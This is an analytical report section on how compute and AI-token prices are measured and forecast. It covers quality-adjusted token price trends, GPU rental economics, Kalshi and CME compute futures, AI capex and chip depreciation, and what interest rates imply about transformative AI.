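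Comparing different chips requires a common unit. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* reports that CME and Silicon Data proposed using one hour of an H100 running at 16-bit precision, with preset coefficients for other chips. The planned futures contracts use ordinary chip-hours instead. The paper, whose authors are developing a rival unit, compares ratings calibrated on real workloads with ratings projected from manufacturers' datasheets. For AMD's MI300X chip, the two ratings differ by 74%. Overheating and slow connections between chips also reduce how much computation a customer receives.

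The value of a chip-hour also depends on the work being done. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on the same B200 machine at different settings. The models' use of individual resources, such as memory bandwidth, varied by a factor of up to 45, but a customer renting by the hour would have paid the same rate for all of them.

### The price of a token at constant quality

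Most companies that use AI pay a developer for *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rather than renting chips. Comparing token prices over time requires adjusting for quality, because the models on sale keep getting better. One method is to choose a benchmark score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes a result from Stanford's AI Index that the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold per year.

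Epoch AI used the same method for several benchmarks and scores. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that prices fell tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly rate of decline varied from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the score, so a forecaster who quotes one rate has to say which capability it refers to.

Newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question, so a price per token can flatter them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. They fitted

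log(cost of benchmark) = a + b × log-odds of score + c × time

so that c gives the trend in cost at a fixed score. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. For those, the cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, an estimate they got by looking only at models anyone can run, where competition keeps margins low, and removing the fall in hardware prices.

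How fast the cost falls depends heavily on the level of performance being matched. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of matching the best group of models fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of matching the weakest group fell only 1.7-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked a different question: how fast prices fell across the whole market, and not just for the cheapest model at each level. National statistics offices often follow the price of each product from month to month. Developers seldom change the price of a model after launch, so with this method Zhu found a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But suppose a developer sells a model for $5 per million tokens and then launches a better one, also for $5. Neither price has changed, yet $5 now buys more. To capture this, Zhu estimated each model's capability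 from 64 benchmarks and fitted

log(price) = a + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a given capability changes. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months when strong, cheap models appeared, and there was no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns against using the rate to forecast later months.

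The estimate also depends on which benchmarks Zhu uses to link old and new models. Six of the ten showed signs that models might have trained on their questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but cut the estimated yearly fall to about 30%, because removing them changed how far apart the models were.

Epoch's newest estimate, by Emberson and Roodman in September 2026, is far higher. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they calculated the cost per question, including all the tokens used, for the cheapest model at each score on five benchmarks. The estimates side by side:

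| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a fixed score | April 2023 – March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch, 2026 | A question at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | A token across the market, at constant capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

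Some of the disagreement arises because Epoch assumes buyers always switch to the cheapest model, which real customers don't do. But even when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price fell just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. The age of the capability probably explains part of the remaining difference. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman found costs fall by 66% a quarter when models first reach a new level and by 32% a quarter two years later, so a forecaster who applies the first rate for two years will predict a price far too low.

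### When tokens get cheaper and tasks get dearer

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This doesn't contradict their other result. Last year's performance gets cheaper, while the newest models are larger and spend more tokens on reasoning. What a customer pays for a completed task is

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

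if failed attempts are easy to spot and the customer simply tries again. In the invented example below, a company moves to a newer chip with twice the computing power and a newer model that reasons for longer. The token price covers only the rent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.80 | +40% |
| Rent per unit of computation | $2.00 | $1.40 | −30% |
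| Tokens per chip-hour | 400,000 | 1,400,000 | +250% |
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $2.00 | −60% |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 120,000 | +500% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.24 | +140% |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| **Cost per completed task** | **$0.25** | **$0.30** | **+20%** |

The token price falls by more than half, but the task costs a fifth more because each attempt uses six times as many tokens. If an employee also has to check every attempt, at $1 per check, the total cost per completed task falls from $2.75 to $1.55. A measure that leaves out people's time can therefore show costs rising when the total is falling.

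The cost of real tasks varies widely. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about $0.055 with a GLM model, at list prices from October 2026. Using several agents instead of one multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4 at the same token prices, depending on the group of models.

The average price per token also depends on the mix of tokens. Developers charge most for tokens the model writes and least for *cached* input, which is text it has already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up only about 3% of coding agents' tokens but at least half of their bill. Zhu's token price assumes one part output to three parts input, a much larger share of output than coding agents produce. Changing the ratio hardly affected Zhu's trend, but using Zhu's price to budget for coding agents would give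 the wrong amount.

Nobody yet has a good long-run index of task prices. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, included a result for completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The revised estimates range from a large fall in price to a large rise. A better estimate would require monthly token counts.

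Rising task costs would matter most to capability forecasters if AI were completing longer tasks only because more was spent on them. Redwood Research tested this by counting a success only when it cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. Time horizons grew almost as fast under caps ranging from a quarter down to one thirty-second of the human cost.

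## Forming expectations of future compute prices

Next year's copper price is tied to today's because copper can be stored. Suppose copper costs $10,000 a tonne, a one-year loan costs 5% and a year in a warehouse costs $100. Nobody should agree to pay much more than $10,600 for copper delivered in a year. If somebody offered $11,000, a trader could borrow money, buy a tonne now, store it, deliver it next year and keep $400 without risk. Other traders would do the same until the profit disappeared.

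Computing power can't be stored, because an unused chip-hour is lost. A trader who thinks next October's H100 hours are overpriced can't buy cheaper hours this October and store them to sell then. Buying a chip isn't an equivalent trade, because the buyer gets every hour the chip will ever run, not just next October's.

### Two unknowns in one price

A *forward price* is a price agreed today for compute to be used, or settled in cash, at a later date. Without storage to pin it down, it is

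forward price = expected spot price + risk premium

The *risk premium* is payment for bearing risk, and it can be negative. A neocloud with loans to repay may accept less than the rent it expects, to be sure of the income. An AI laboratory that fears running out of chips may pay more than the rent it expects.

Forecasters can see the forward price, but not how much of it is the rent traders expect and how much is a premium. A forward price of $2.80 could mean that traders expect $2.60 and the premium is $0.20, or that they expect $3.00 and the premium is −$0.20. Once the actual rent is known, the forward price minus that rent equals the premium minus the forecast error. Averaging many of these differences gives an estimate of the premium, because the errors average out, but this can take years. If the premium is $0.10 and the errors have a standard deviation of $0.60, it takes 144 independent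 observations to reduce the standard error of the average to $0.05, half the premium, which is 12 years at one observation a month.

Electricity is the closest precedent, since it is also hard to store and has long had forward markets. *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets* (2026) builds on a model that Bessembinder and Lemmon published in 2002, in which

risk premium = a × variance of spot price + b × skewness of spot price

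Skewness is high when prices occasionally spike. In the original model, a is normally negative and b positive, roughly because sellers accept a lower forward price to avoid ordinary price swings and buyers accept a higher one to avoid spikes. Chip rents are probably skewed too, but estimating a and b requires long records of both spot and forward prices, and compute has no long record of either.

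A private forward deal also depends on the supplier surviving. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, therefore treats reserved capacity as partly a commodity and partly a loan to the provider. If a customer prepays 25% of a $2.40 hourly rent and there is a 5% chance that the provider fails before delivering anything, the expected loss is 3 cents an hour. If the provider does fail, the customer may also have to find replacement chips in a worse market.

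### What it costs to own a chip

With no reliable forward price to read, many forecasters start from costs. Companies won't keep buying chips to rent out unless they expect the rent to cover the expense, so over several years the rent should stay near the level at which an owner breaks even:

break-even rent = installed cost / (A × rented hours per year) + running cost per rented hour

A = (1 − (1 + i)^−n) / i

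Here i is the cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and investors require), n is the number of years the owner can rent the chip out, and dividing the purchase price by A converts it into equal yearly payments. Suppose an installed chip costs $35,000, the cost of capital is 10%, and running costs are $0.40 an hour. At 80% utilisation, customers rent the chip for 7,008 hours a year. Over five years A is 3.79, so the owner needs $9,233 a year, or $1.32 per rented hour. Adding the running cost gives $1.72.

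The inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with some of them:

| Change to the five-year case | Break-even rent |
|---|---|
| None | $1.72 |
| Three years of rental instead of five | $2.41 |
| 60% utilisation | $2.16 |
| 15% cost of capital | $1.89 |
| $50,000 per installed chip | $2.28 |
| Rent falls 20% a year | $2.45 in the first year |

The installed cost is one of the less certain inputs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts an H100 at about $30,000 and notes that a large cluster also needs cooling, power equipment, fast connections and specialised staff. An allowance of $5,000 for the extra equipment could easily be too low.

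In the last row of the table, the rent starts at $2.45 and drops to about $1.00 by the fifth year. A one-year rent well above $1.72 therefore doesn't prove that the owner is making unusual profits, since the owner may need it to make up for lower rents in later years.

The formula can also be used to calculate how many years an owner needs to break even at a given rent. If the rent stays constant, an owner with these costs breaks even after 5.1 years at $1.70, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's one-year range in October 2025, and after 3.1 years at March's $2.35.

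Costs are a poor guide to next year's rent, though. Once an owner has bought a chip, renting it out for anything above the $0.40 running cost is better than leaving it idle. In a shortage, costs put no ceiling on rents until more chips arrive. SemiAnalysis argued in spring 2026 that AI tools return five to ten times what customers spend on them, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But SemiAnalysis is itself a heavy user of AI tools, and many customers probably get a much lower return.

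### Rates implied by longer contracts

Contracts of different lengths contain some information about later rents. Suppose a one-year rental costs $2.35 an hour and a two-year rental costs $2.15. The two-year customer pays less in the first year than the one-year customer does, and the provider will accept that only if $2.15 looks good enough for the second year. With a cost of capital i,

implied second-year rate = two-year rate + (1 + i) × (two-year rate − one-year rate)

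which gives 2.15 − 1.1 × 0.20 = $1.93. Adding an invented three-year contract at $2.00 extends the calculation:

| Contract | Hourly rate | Implied rate for its final year | The same, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| Two years | $2.15 | $1.93 | $1.95 |
| Three years | $2.00 | $1.65 | $1.70 |

The three-year contract looks only 15% cheaper than the one-year contract, but it implies a 30% fall in rent by the third year.

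Silicon Data, which also publishes the rental indices behind CME's planned futures, sells a forward curve based on this idea. The curve provides term rates (the cost of locking in a chip today for a given period) and the forward rates they imply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to a post on a forum of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, implied rates follow from prices that customers are willing to pay, so they are not simply someone's forecast. Traders call a curve *contango* when forward rates are above the spot price and *backwardation* when they are below it. Contango is a sign that the market expects growing demand or lasting shortages, according to the post, but it could equally be a sign that nervous buyers are paying a risk premium.

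The implied rate also depends on somebody being able to exploit a mismatch between one-year and two-year prices. If two-year contracts were too cheap, a customer could sign one, sublet the first year at the one-year rate and keep cheap capacity for the second. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters, but finding a subtenant takes more work than selling a bond.

Without discounting, the calculation also doubles any error in the two-year rate. If the true two-year rate could be anywhere from $2.00 to $2.30, the second-year rate could be anywhere from $1.65 to $2.25. Ranges that wide are normal in SemiAnalysis's survey of one-year rents. Customers who sign for different lengths also tend to differ in size, creditworthiness and how much they prepay, so part of the gap between one-year and two-year rates reflects those differences rather than expectations. Only paying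 subscribers can see SemiAnalysis's full set of rates, from three months to five years.

### When a better chip arrives

An old chip competes with newer ones. If customers can freely choose between them, and the new chip does r times as much work per hour, then

old chip's rent ≤ new chip's rent / r

If r is 2, a B200 at $3.68 an hour should keep the H100's price at or below $1.84. But SemiAnalysis's composite index put the H100 at $2.82 in April 2026. B200s were nearly impossible to find, so customers could not freely choose between the two chips. The ratio also varies by workload. SemiAnalysis says that the newest systems are best for running large models, while the H100 can still offer the best value for some training jobs.

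A forecaster has to predict a new chip's price, its performance and how many will be available, which is the hardest of the three. Suppose a future chip costs $50,000 to install and $0.60 an hour to run. With the other inputs as before, it breaks even over five years at $2.48 an hour. If it does 2.5 times the work of an H100 and anybody can rent one, an H100 hour is worth at most $0.99. If the new chips stay sold out, an H100 might still rent for $3.00 an hour. A company that thinks both outcomes equally likely has an average forecast of about $2.00, but it doesn't expect that price in either case, so it would do better to budget for both outcomes.

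### The Hopper case

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) to drop considerably with the arrival of Blackwell chips such as the B200, which deliver computation at a much lower cost. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers assumed the decline would be steep and unstoppable, and financial analysts criticised companies that spread the cost of their chips over six years.

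Blackwell did arrive, but one-year H100 rents rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons. Demand for Hopper chips held firm in late 2025, as companies adopted open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and used AI more overall. In January, memory prices, already rising, jumped. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some companies delayed or abandoned plans to install new chips, so part of the expected supply never appeared.

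Meanwhile, demand kept growing. Image and video generators used huge numbers of tokens, as did coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 Hopper chips, half had none left by March. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

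Old chips did not return to the market either. Leading AI laboratories renewed their Hopper contracts while installing large Blackwell clusters. Some customers renewed at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

The argument that better chips will lower rents for older ones holds only if demand stays roughly the same, but demand grew faster than the new supply. A forecaster in October 2025 could hardly have known how far memory prices would rise, but anyone renting chips could already see that demand for Hoppers was strong. The popular forecast that Hopper rents would fall once Blackwell arrived is also hard to score, because it gave no date and may yet come true.

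SemiAnalysis concluded that compute rental prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It acknowledged that investors disagreed, pointing to shares in neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which were near the bottom of their recent range. It listed three things to watch: how quickly new Blackwell clusters opened, whether the shortage of chips and memory worsened, and whether AI labs' revenue kept growing.

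Later data mostly point the same way. The survey midpoint rose slightly to $2.40 in April. H100 rents slipped after a peak in May, but in late October they were still 35% higher than in January, according to Ornn. In November, Nvidia mentioned Hopper renewals at up to twice the original rate, although B300 rents were falling by then.

### Kalshi's forward curves

In July 2026, Kalshi (2026) launched forward curves for Nvidia's B200, H200 and older A100 chips. The curves come entirely from trading on its own prediction market. Nobody can trade the curves, but companies can use them as a reference when they negotiate private deals.

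The underlying contracts are bets on whether a rent will exceed some level. On 6 August, for example, traders could pay 30 cents for a contract worth $1 if the H200's average rent for August came out above $5, as Fortune reported. Ignoring fees and any risk premium, that is a 30% probability. A set of such contracts for the same month gives a whole distribution. Take these invented prices:

| Contract pays $1 if the rent exceeds | Price | Implied chance of landing between this level and the next |
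|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.95 | 25% |
| $2.50 | $0.70 | 40% |
| $3.00 | $0.30 | 20% |
| $3.50 | $0.10 | 10% |
| $4.00 | $0.00 | – |

The remaining 5% is the chance of a rent below $2.00. Taking the midpoint of each band, and $1.75 for the lowest, gives an average of about $2.78. Repeating this for later months produces a curve. The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power* says that Kalshi uses an algorithm to join its weekly and monthly contracts into a single curve reaching up to a year ahead. Kalshi's published curves suggested that compute would cost about the same throughout.

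A flat curve could mean that traders expect stable rents, or that they have no strong view and stay close to the latest price. Trading has sometimes been extremely thin. *NVIDIA H100 SXM Compute Price Up or Down by Apr 10, 2026?*, a market summary by Octagon AI, counted 160 contracts in total, so the market could pay out at most $160, yet traders moved the probability of a rise from very low to above 50%. Kalshi launched its curves three months later, and volume may have grown since, but *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) still described parts of this trade as barely active in August.

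Allium's finding that prices were typically about 10% off two days before the close isn't encouraging either, because nearly all the rents that go into a monthly average would already be known by then. Webull cautions that six contracts are far too few to draw a firm conclusion, and suggests watching whether Kalshi's forecasts begin to move before spot prices do. That is a sensible test, because a curve that only follows the spot price gives forecasters no new information.

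The contracts settle on Ornn's index of spot rents, but most compute is sold under longer agreements. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, points out that the largest AI companies signed multiyear deals long ago, so the hourly rent has little effect on what they pay. The curve is more useful to a start-up that rents by the month. It is least useful to the company budgeting for H100s in October 2027, because Kalshi's three curves did not include the H100 and extended only a year ahead.

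### CME's futures and the regulator

Exchange-traded futures could provide a better forward curve, with larger traders and later dates. CME Group (2026) announced in August that it would launch futures on the H100 and B200 on 5 October if the regulator did not object. Each contract represents the rent for one chip for a month, or 730 hours according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's indices, so no one has to deliver any computing.

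A neocloud with 1,000 H100s could sell 1,000 contracts for a given month at $2.60. If the index then averages $2.10, the futures pay it 730,000 × $0.50 = $365,000. This makes up for the lower rent only if the neocloud's own rents fall by about as much as the index. If they fall by $0.80 instead, it is still $219,000 short.

Such mismatches could be large, because Silicon Data's indices follow on-demand rents. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell slightly while one-year H100 rents rose by $0.65. A customer who had used futures on a similar index to protect against rising one-year rents would have gained nothing from them.

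The CFTC had deeper doubts, and in August it asked for public comments. It noted that exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Providers set many of the posted rental rates that go into compute indices. The CFTC asked how to stop a provider from changing a posted rate, moving its capacity to another venue or refusing to trade while the index is being calculated. It also asked whether it should allow a contract to settle on data that it cannot check.

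Thin indices worry regulators because a trader can profit by moving them. Suppose an index averages the prices of 20,000 hours rented in a month. A trader who rents 4,000 of those hours at $0.50 above the market price spends an extra $2,000 and raises the index by $0.10. If the trader also holds 1,000 futures contracts, each covering 730 hours, the rise earns them $73,000 on the contracts.

CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about the long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). The CFTC still extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, after telling CME on 21 September that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to a Chinese news report, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026). *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports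 that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request by late October.

金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times and The Information, reports that CME agreed in a letter of 4 November to a further 60-day delay. The CFTC had requested the delay, and CME agreed on condition that no other regulated US exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime. Counted from 9 November, the 60 days end on 8 January 2027, so CME's contracts were still unapproved at the start of December and trading could start in early 2027 at the earliest. Intercontinental Exchange also plans futures that would settle on Ornn's indices, and Nodal Exchange plans futures that would use Compute Desk's.

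Some of the public comments came from people with a stake in the outcome. Andrawes Bahou, the head of Compute Desk, warned that indices of on-demand and short-term rentals would very probably be manipulated, because they rely on small samples and are cheap to move. His firm's index uses private deals for reserved capacity. The investor Andreessen Horowitz argued that without a US market, trading would move to scattered or offshore venues. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thought futures were useful in principle but noted that related companies could trade with each other to give a false impression of demand. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts that settle on Silicon Data's indices. The CFTC will presumably want to examine this connection.

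### What a futures price would reveal

A liquid futures market would give people who forecast AI progress their first market price reflecting beliefs about AI demand several years ahead. CME's design allows positions up to three years out. On this point, the CFTC's request relies on *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, a paper that Federico Bandi released in July 2026. Bandi treats the price of compute as the result of supply from companies that build data centres and demand from those that develop and run AI models. Supply depends on the cost of chips, energy and construction. Demand depends on how valuable it is to train and run models, and so ultimately on how widely people use AI.

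If the forward rent for 2028 rose by $0.50, traders might expect AI to be more useful or electricity and memory to be more expensive. A forecaster could partly separate these explanations by checking electricity and memory prices for the same period. In early 2026 both explanations were true, since more expensive memory limited supply while agents raised demand.

Bandi also estimates that the AI chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025 provided computing services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. This threefold range gives an idea of how uncertain even the current value of compute is.

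### Futures on ageing hardware

An earlier attempt to trade computing power failed. In 2014 the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse launched a cloud exchange where companies could buy and sell spare capacity. Its former chief executive told The Economist that standardising ordinary processors proved too difficult and connecting different cloud systems too expensive (*How to turn compute into a financial asset*, 2026). Cash settlement avoids the need to connect systems, because buyers and sellers exchange only money. Standardisation is still a problem, although a contract on one chip model is easier to define than one on computing in general.

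*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) objects to futures on chips because new chips appear every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete by delivery. This objection is serious, but it is weaker against futures on chip rents, because an old chip still earns rent and a contract that pays according to that rent lets the chip's owner insure against obsolescence. H100 rents also rose when the chip was more than three years old, so a newer generation doesn't automatically make an older one worthless.

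The paper's point about Nvidia is harder to answer, because Nvidia has more than 80% of the market and influences prices far more than any farmer influences the price of wheat. It also knows before anyone else when its next chips will ship and in what numbers. A trader who agrees a forward price for 2028 has to guess both, and may demand a larger risk premium as a result. The investment firm Variant also argues in *Compute as a Commodity* that there is less for futures trading to reveal when a few large suppliers set the price. Rental supply is less concentrated than chip supply, since many neoclouds compete with the large cloud companies, but most of them buy their chips from Nvidia.

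Ageing is likely to cause the most trouble for contracts that settle furthest in the future. As customers move to newer chips, the index is calculated from fewer H100 rentals, so it becomes noisier and easier to manipulate. A forecaster who wants the price of computation rather than of one chip would have to use H100 prices for near dates and B200 prices for later ones, and estimate how much work each chip does. An H100 contract bought in early 2027 and settled in early 2030 would depend on the rental price of a chip about eight years old, provided that enough people still rent H100s to calculate an index.

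## Forming expectations of AI investment and revenue

The price of renting an H100 in 2030 will depend partly on how many newer chips companies buy before then. Much of what companies publish about their spending is a forecast, and even their accounts rely on an assumption about how long chips will last.

### From announcements to a forecast

Analysts usually start with *guidance*, a company's published estimate of its own revenue or capex (here mainly spending on data centres and chips) in a coming period. Companies revise their guidance during the year, and analysts can use past revisions to improve their forecasts. Suppose a company has raised its capex guidance by about 10% in each of the last three years and now issues guidance of $100 billion. Revisions to a rational forecast should be unpredictable, so the pattern suggests that the guidance is too low and gives an analyst a reason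 to forecast $110 billion. It isn't a strong reason, because one AI boom could have caused all three increases.

Capex also depends on both the price of equipment and the quantity bought. If servers cost 30% more and a company buys 10% more of them, its spending rises 43%. A forecaster who relied on capex and ignored the price rise would badly overestimate the supply of computing power. Server prices jumped in early 2026.

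Supply limits can keep spending below the plan. Besides the memory shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis pointed to a lack of capacity on one of TSMC's advanced chip production lines. A company can spend only the smaller of what it wants to spend and what suppliers can deliver. Suppose each amount is equally likely to be $90 billion or $110 billion, independently of the other. Both average $100 billion, but the smaller of the two averages $95 billion, because there is only a one-in-four chance that both are $110 billion. A forecaster who averages the plan and the supply estimate will therefore tend to overestimate spending.

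Shortages can also inflate orders. According to SemiAnalysis, neoclouds that see supply tightening buy hardware early to avoid further price increases, which makes the shortage worse. Some of those orders are driven by fear of missing out on chips rather than by demand from AI users, and they will probably be the first to disappear when supply improves.

*Purchase commitments* look firmer than guidance because a customer has signed a contract, but the contract may allow cancellation or the customer may run out of money. A five-year contract worth $10 billion might require 20% in advance and the rest in equal yearly payments. If there is a 10% chance each year that the customer stops paying for good, the expected total is $7.9 billion. Several suppliers may also depend on the same AI laboratory, and they would all lose income if it stopped paying.

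A forecaster who adds up announced commitments can count the same chips twice. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a neocloud and sublets it to an AI laboratory. The neocloud can borrow more cheaply because the hyperscaler has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue. If the laboratory commits $5.5 billion and the hyperscaler commits $5 billion, the announcements total $10.5 billion, but the laboratory is the only company using the chips and pays $5.5 billion. The chips also won't appear in the hyperscaler's capex, because the neocloud buys them.

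AI companies often report revenue as a *run rate*, usually the latest month's revenue times twelve. When Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $25 billion in about a quarter, its monthly revenue went from $0.75 billion to $2.08 billion. If monthly revenue grew at a steady rate, the company took in about $4.6 billion over those three months, or $18.5 billion annualized, which is 26% less than the run rate. A run rate also understates the next year's revenue if growth continues. Over the following twelve months, revenue would be $25 billion if monthly revenue stayed flat and $49 billion if it grew 10% a month. The latest month may also be unusually good, and run rates are usually unaudited.

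Long-range forecasts of capex include an implicit forecast of revenue. Goldman Sachs estimated AI capex at $7.6 trillion over five years, according to a Reuters column. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on capex in 2025. From that base, spending would have to grow about 44% a year to total $7.6 trillion over 2026 to 2030, reaching $2.8 trillion in 2030. The comparison is rough because the 2025 estimate covers only five companies and includes their non-AI capex.

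Once everything was in use, owners would need about $2 trillion a year in revenue beyond their running costs to recover $7.6 trillion, assuming the assets last five years and the cost of capital is 10%. They would actually need somewhat less, because buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. An investor who accepts the spending forecast should still be able to say who will pay roughly that much.

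### The life of a chip as a forecast

Companies don't subtract the whole price of a chip from their profit in the year they buy it. They spread it over the years they expect to use the chip:

yearly depreciation = (purchase cost − expected resale value) / expected life

If a company buys $30 billion of chips and expects no resale value, its depreciation is $5 billion a year if it assumes the chips will last six years and $10 billion if it assumes three. If the chips earn $9 billion a year after running costs, the company reports a yearly profit of $4 billion under the six-year assumption and a loss of $1 billion under the three-year one. The assumption doesn't affect the cash the company receives, except possibly through taxes.

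Later years show whether the company chose well:

| How long the chips earn | Life in the accounts | Profit in each of years 1–3 | Profit in years 4–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | Six years | $4 billion | $4 billion a year | $24 billion |
| Six years | Three years | −$1 billion | $9 billion a year | $24 billion |
| Three years | Six years | $4 billion | −$15 billion in total | −$3 billion |
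| Three years | Three years | −$1 billion | 0 | −$3 billion |

In the third row, the company reports $12 billion of profit before discovering that the chips are worthless. Half their purchase price is still on its books, so it has to subtract the remaining $15 billion at once. The early profits would have badly misled investors who relied on them, even though the company added everything up correctly.

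The assumed life of chips affects reported profits most while spending is growing. A company that bought $30 billion of chips every year would eventually report $30 billion of depreciation a year whether it assumed a six-year life (six purchases at $5 billion each) or a three-year life (three at $10 billion each). If its purchases grew 44% a year, depreciation would settle at 48% of the current year's purchases with a six-year life and 73% with a three-year life.

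The analysts who criticised six-year useful lives expected rents for old chips to fall steeply. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents lengthen a chip's useful life. It reports that some renewed H100 contracts run through 2028, so a chip first used in early 2023 would bring in rent until it was almost six years old. These renewals support a six-year life, but customers signed them during a shortage.

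Both sides could be partly right. If a chip works for six years but its income after running costs falls 30% a year, it earns 74% of the six-year total in the first three years. Equal yearly depreciation would subtract only half the chip's cost over those three years, so early profits would look too high even though the six-year life was correct. Analysts therefore need to forecast the chip's income after running costs in years four to six, not just whether it will still be in use.

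### What interest rates could reveal

Investors' expectations are hard to infer from share prices, because a share's price depends on both the company's expected profits and the rate at which investors discount future money, and a change in either can move the price. An ordinary government bond makes fixed payments, so its price mostly reflects how investors value money at different dates.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that such prices can help forecast very advanced AI. In the standard theory,

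real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × g

The *real* rate is the interest rate after inflation. Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more and save less, which raises interest rates. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 3% if people expect 2% growth and 11% if they expect 10%.

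Fear of extinction also raises the real interest rate, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money. If they expect a 0.5% chance of extinction every year, the rate rises by about 0.5 percentage points. A forecaster therefore couldn't tell from a high real rate whether investors expected AI to make them richer or to cause extinction.

The formula gives a misleading answer when growth is very uncertain. Suppose growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 20% after ten years. With the same ρ and γ, and with continuous compounding, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents today in the first case. In the second it is worth about 1 cent, because a dollar would mean so little to people that rich. An investor who thinks the cases equally likely would pay 21 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 5.2%:

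| Chance of 20% growth after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond is valuable mainly if there is no boom. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years has almost the same effect as a 10% chance of the boom. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they give it no chance.

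Chow and colleagues first posted their argument in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They argued that the low rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. *AGI and the EMH*, the copy of the post on Chow's site, adds that markets were decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. The argument also depends on growth and interest rates moving together. Chow and colleagues found that they do so across countries, but earlier studies using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation found a modest or even negative relationship.

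Even if markets are wrong, the trade that would correct them is unattractive. An investor who bets against the 30-year bond above gains if other investors come to think the boom is 50% likely, because the price falls from 41 to 21 cents. Until then, the bet loses about 3% a year, and it could take many years to pay off. The investor will probably be rich anyway if the boom comes, and won't be able to collect if AI kills everyone. The people with the strongest beliefs may therefore have little reason to trade on them, so the price may not reflect those beliefs.

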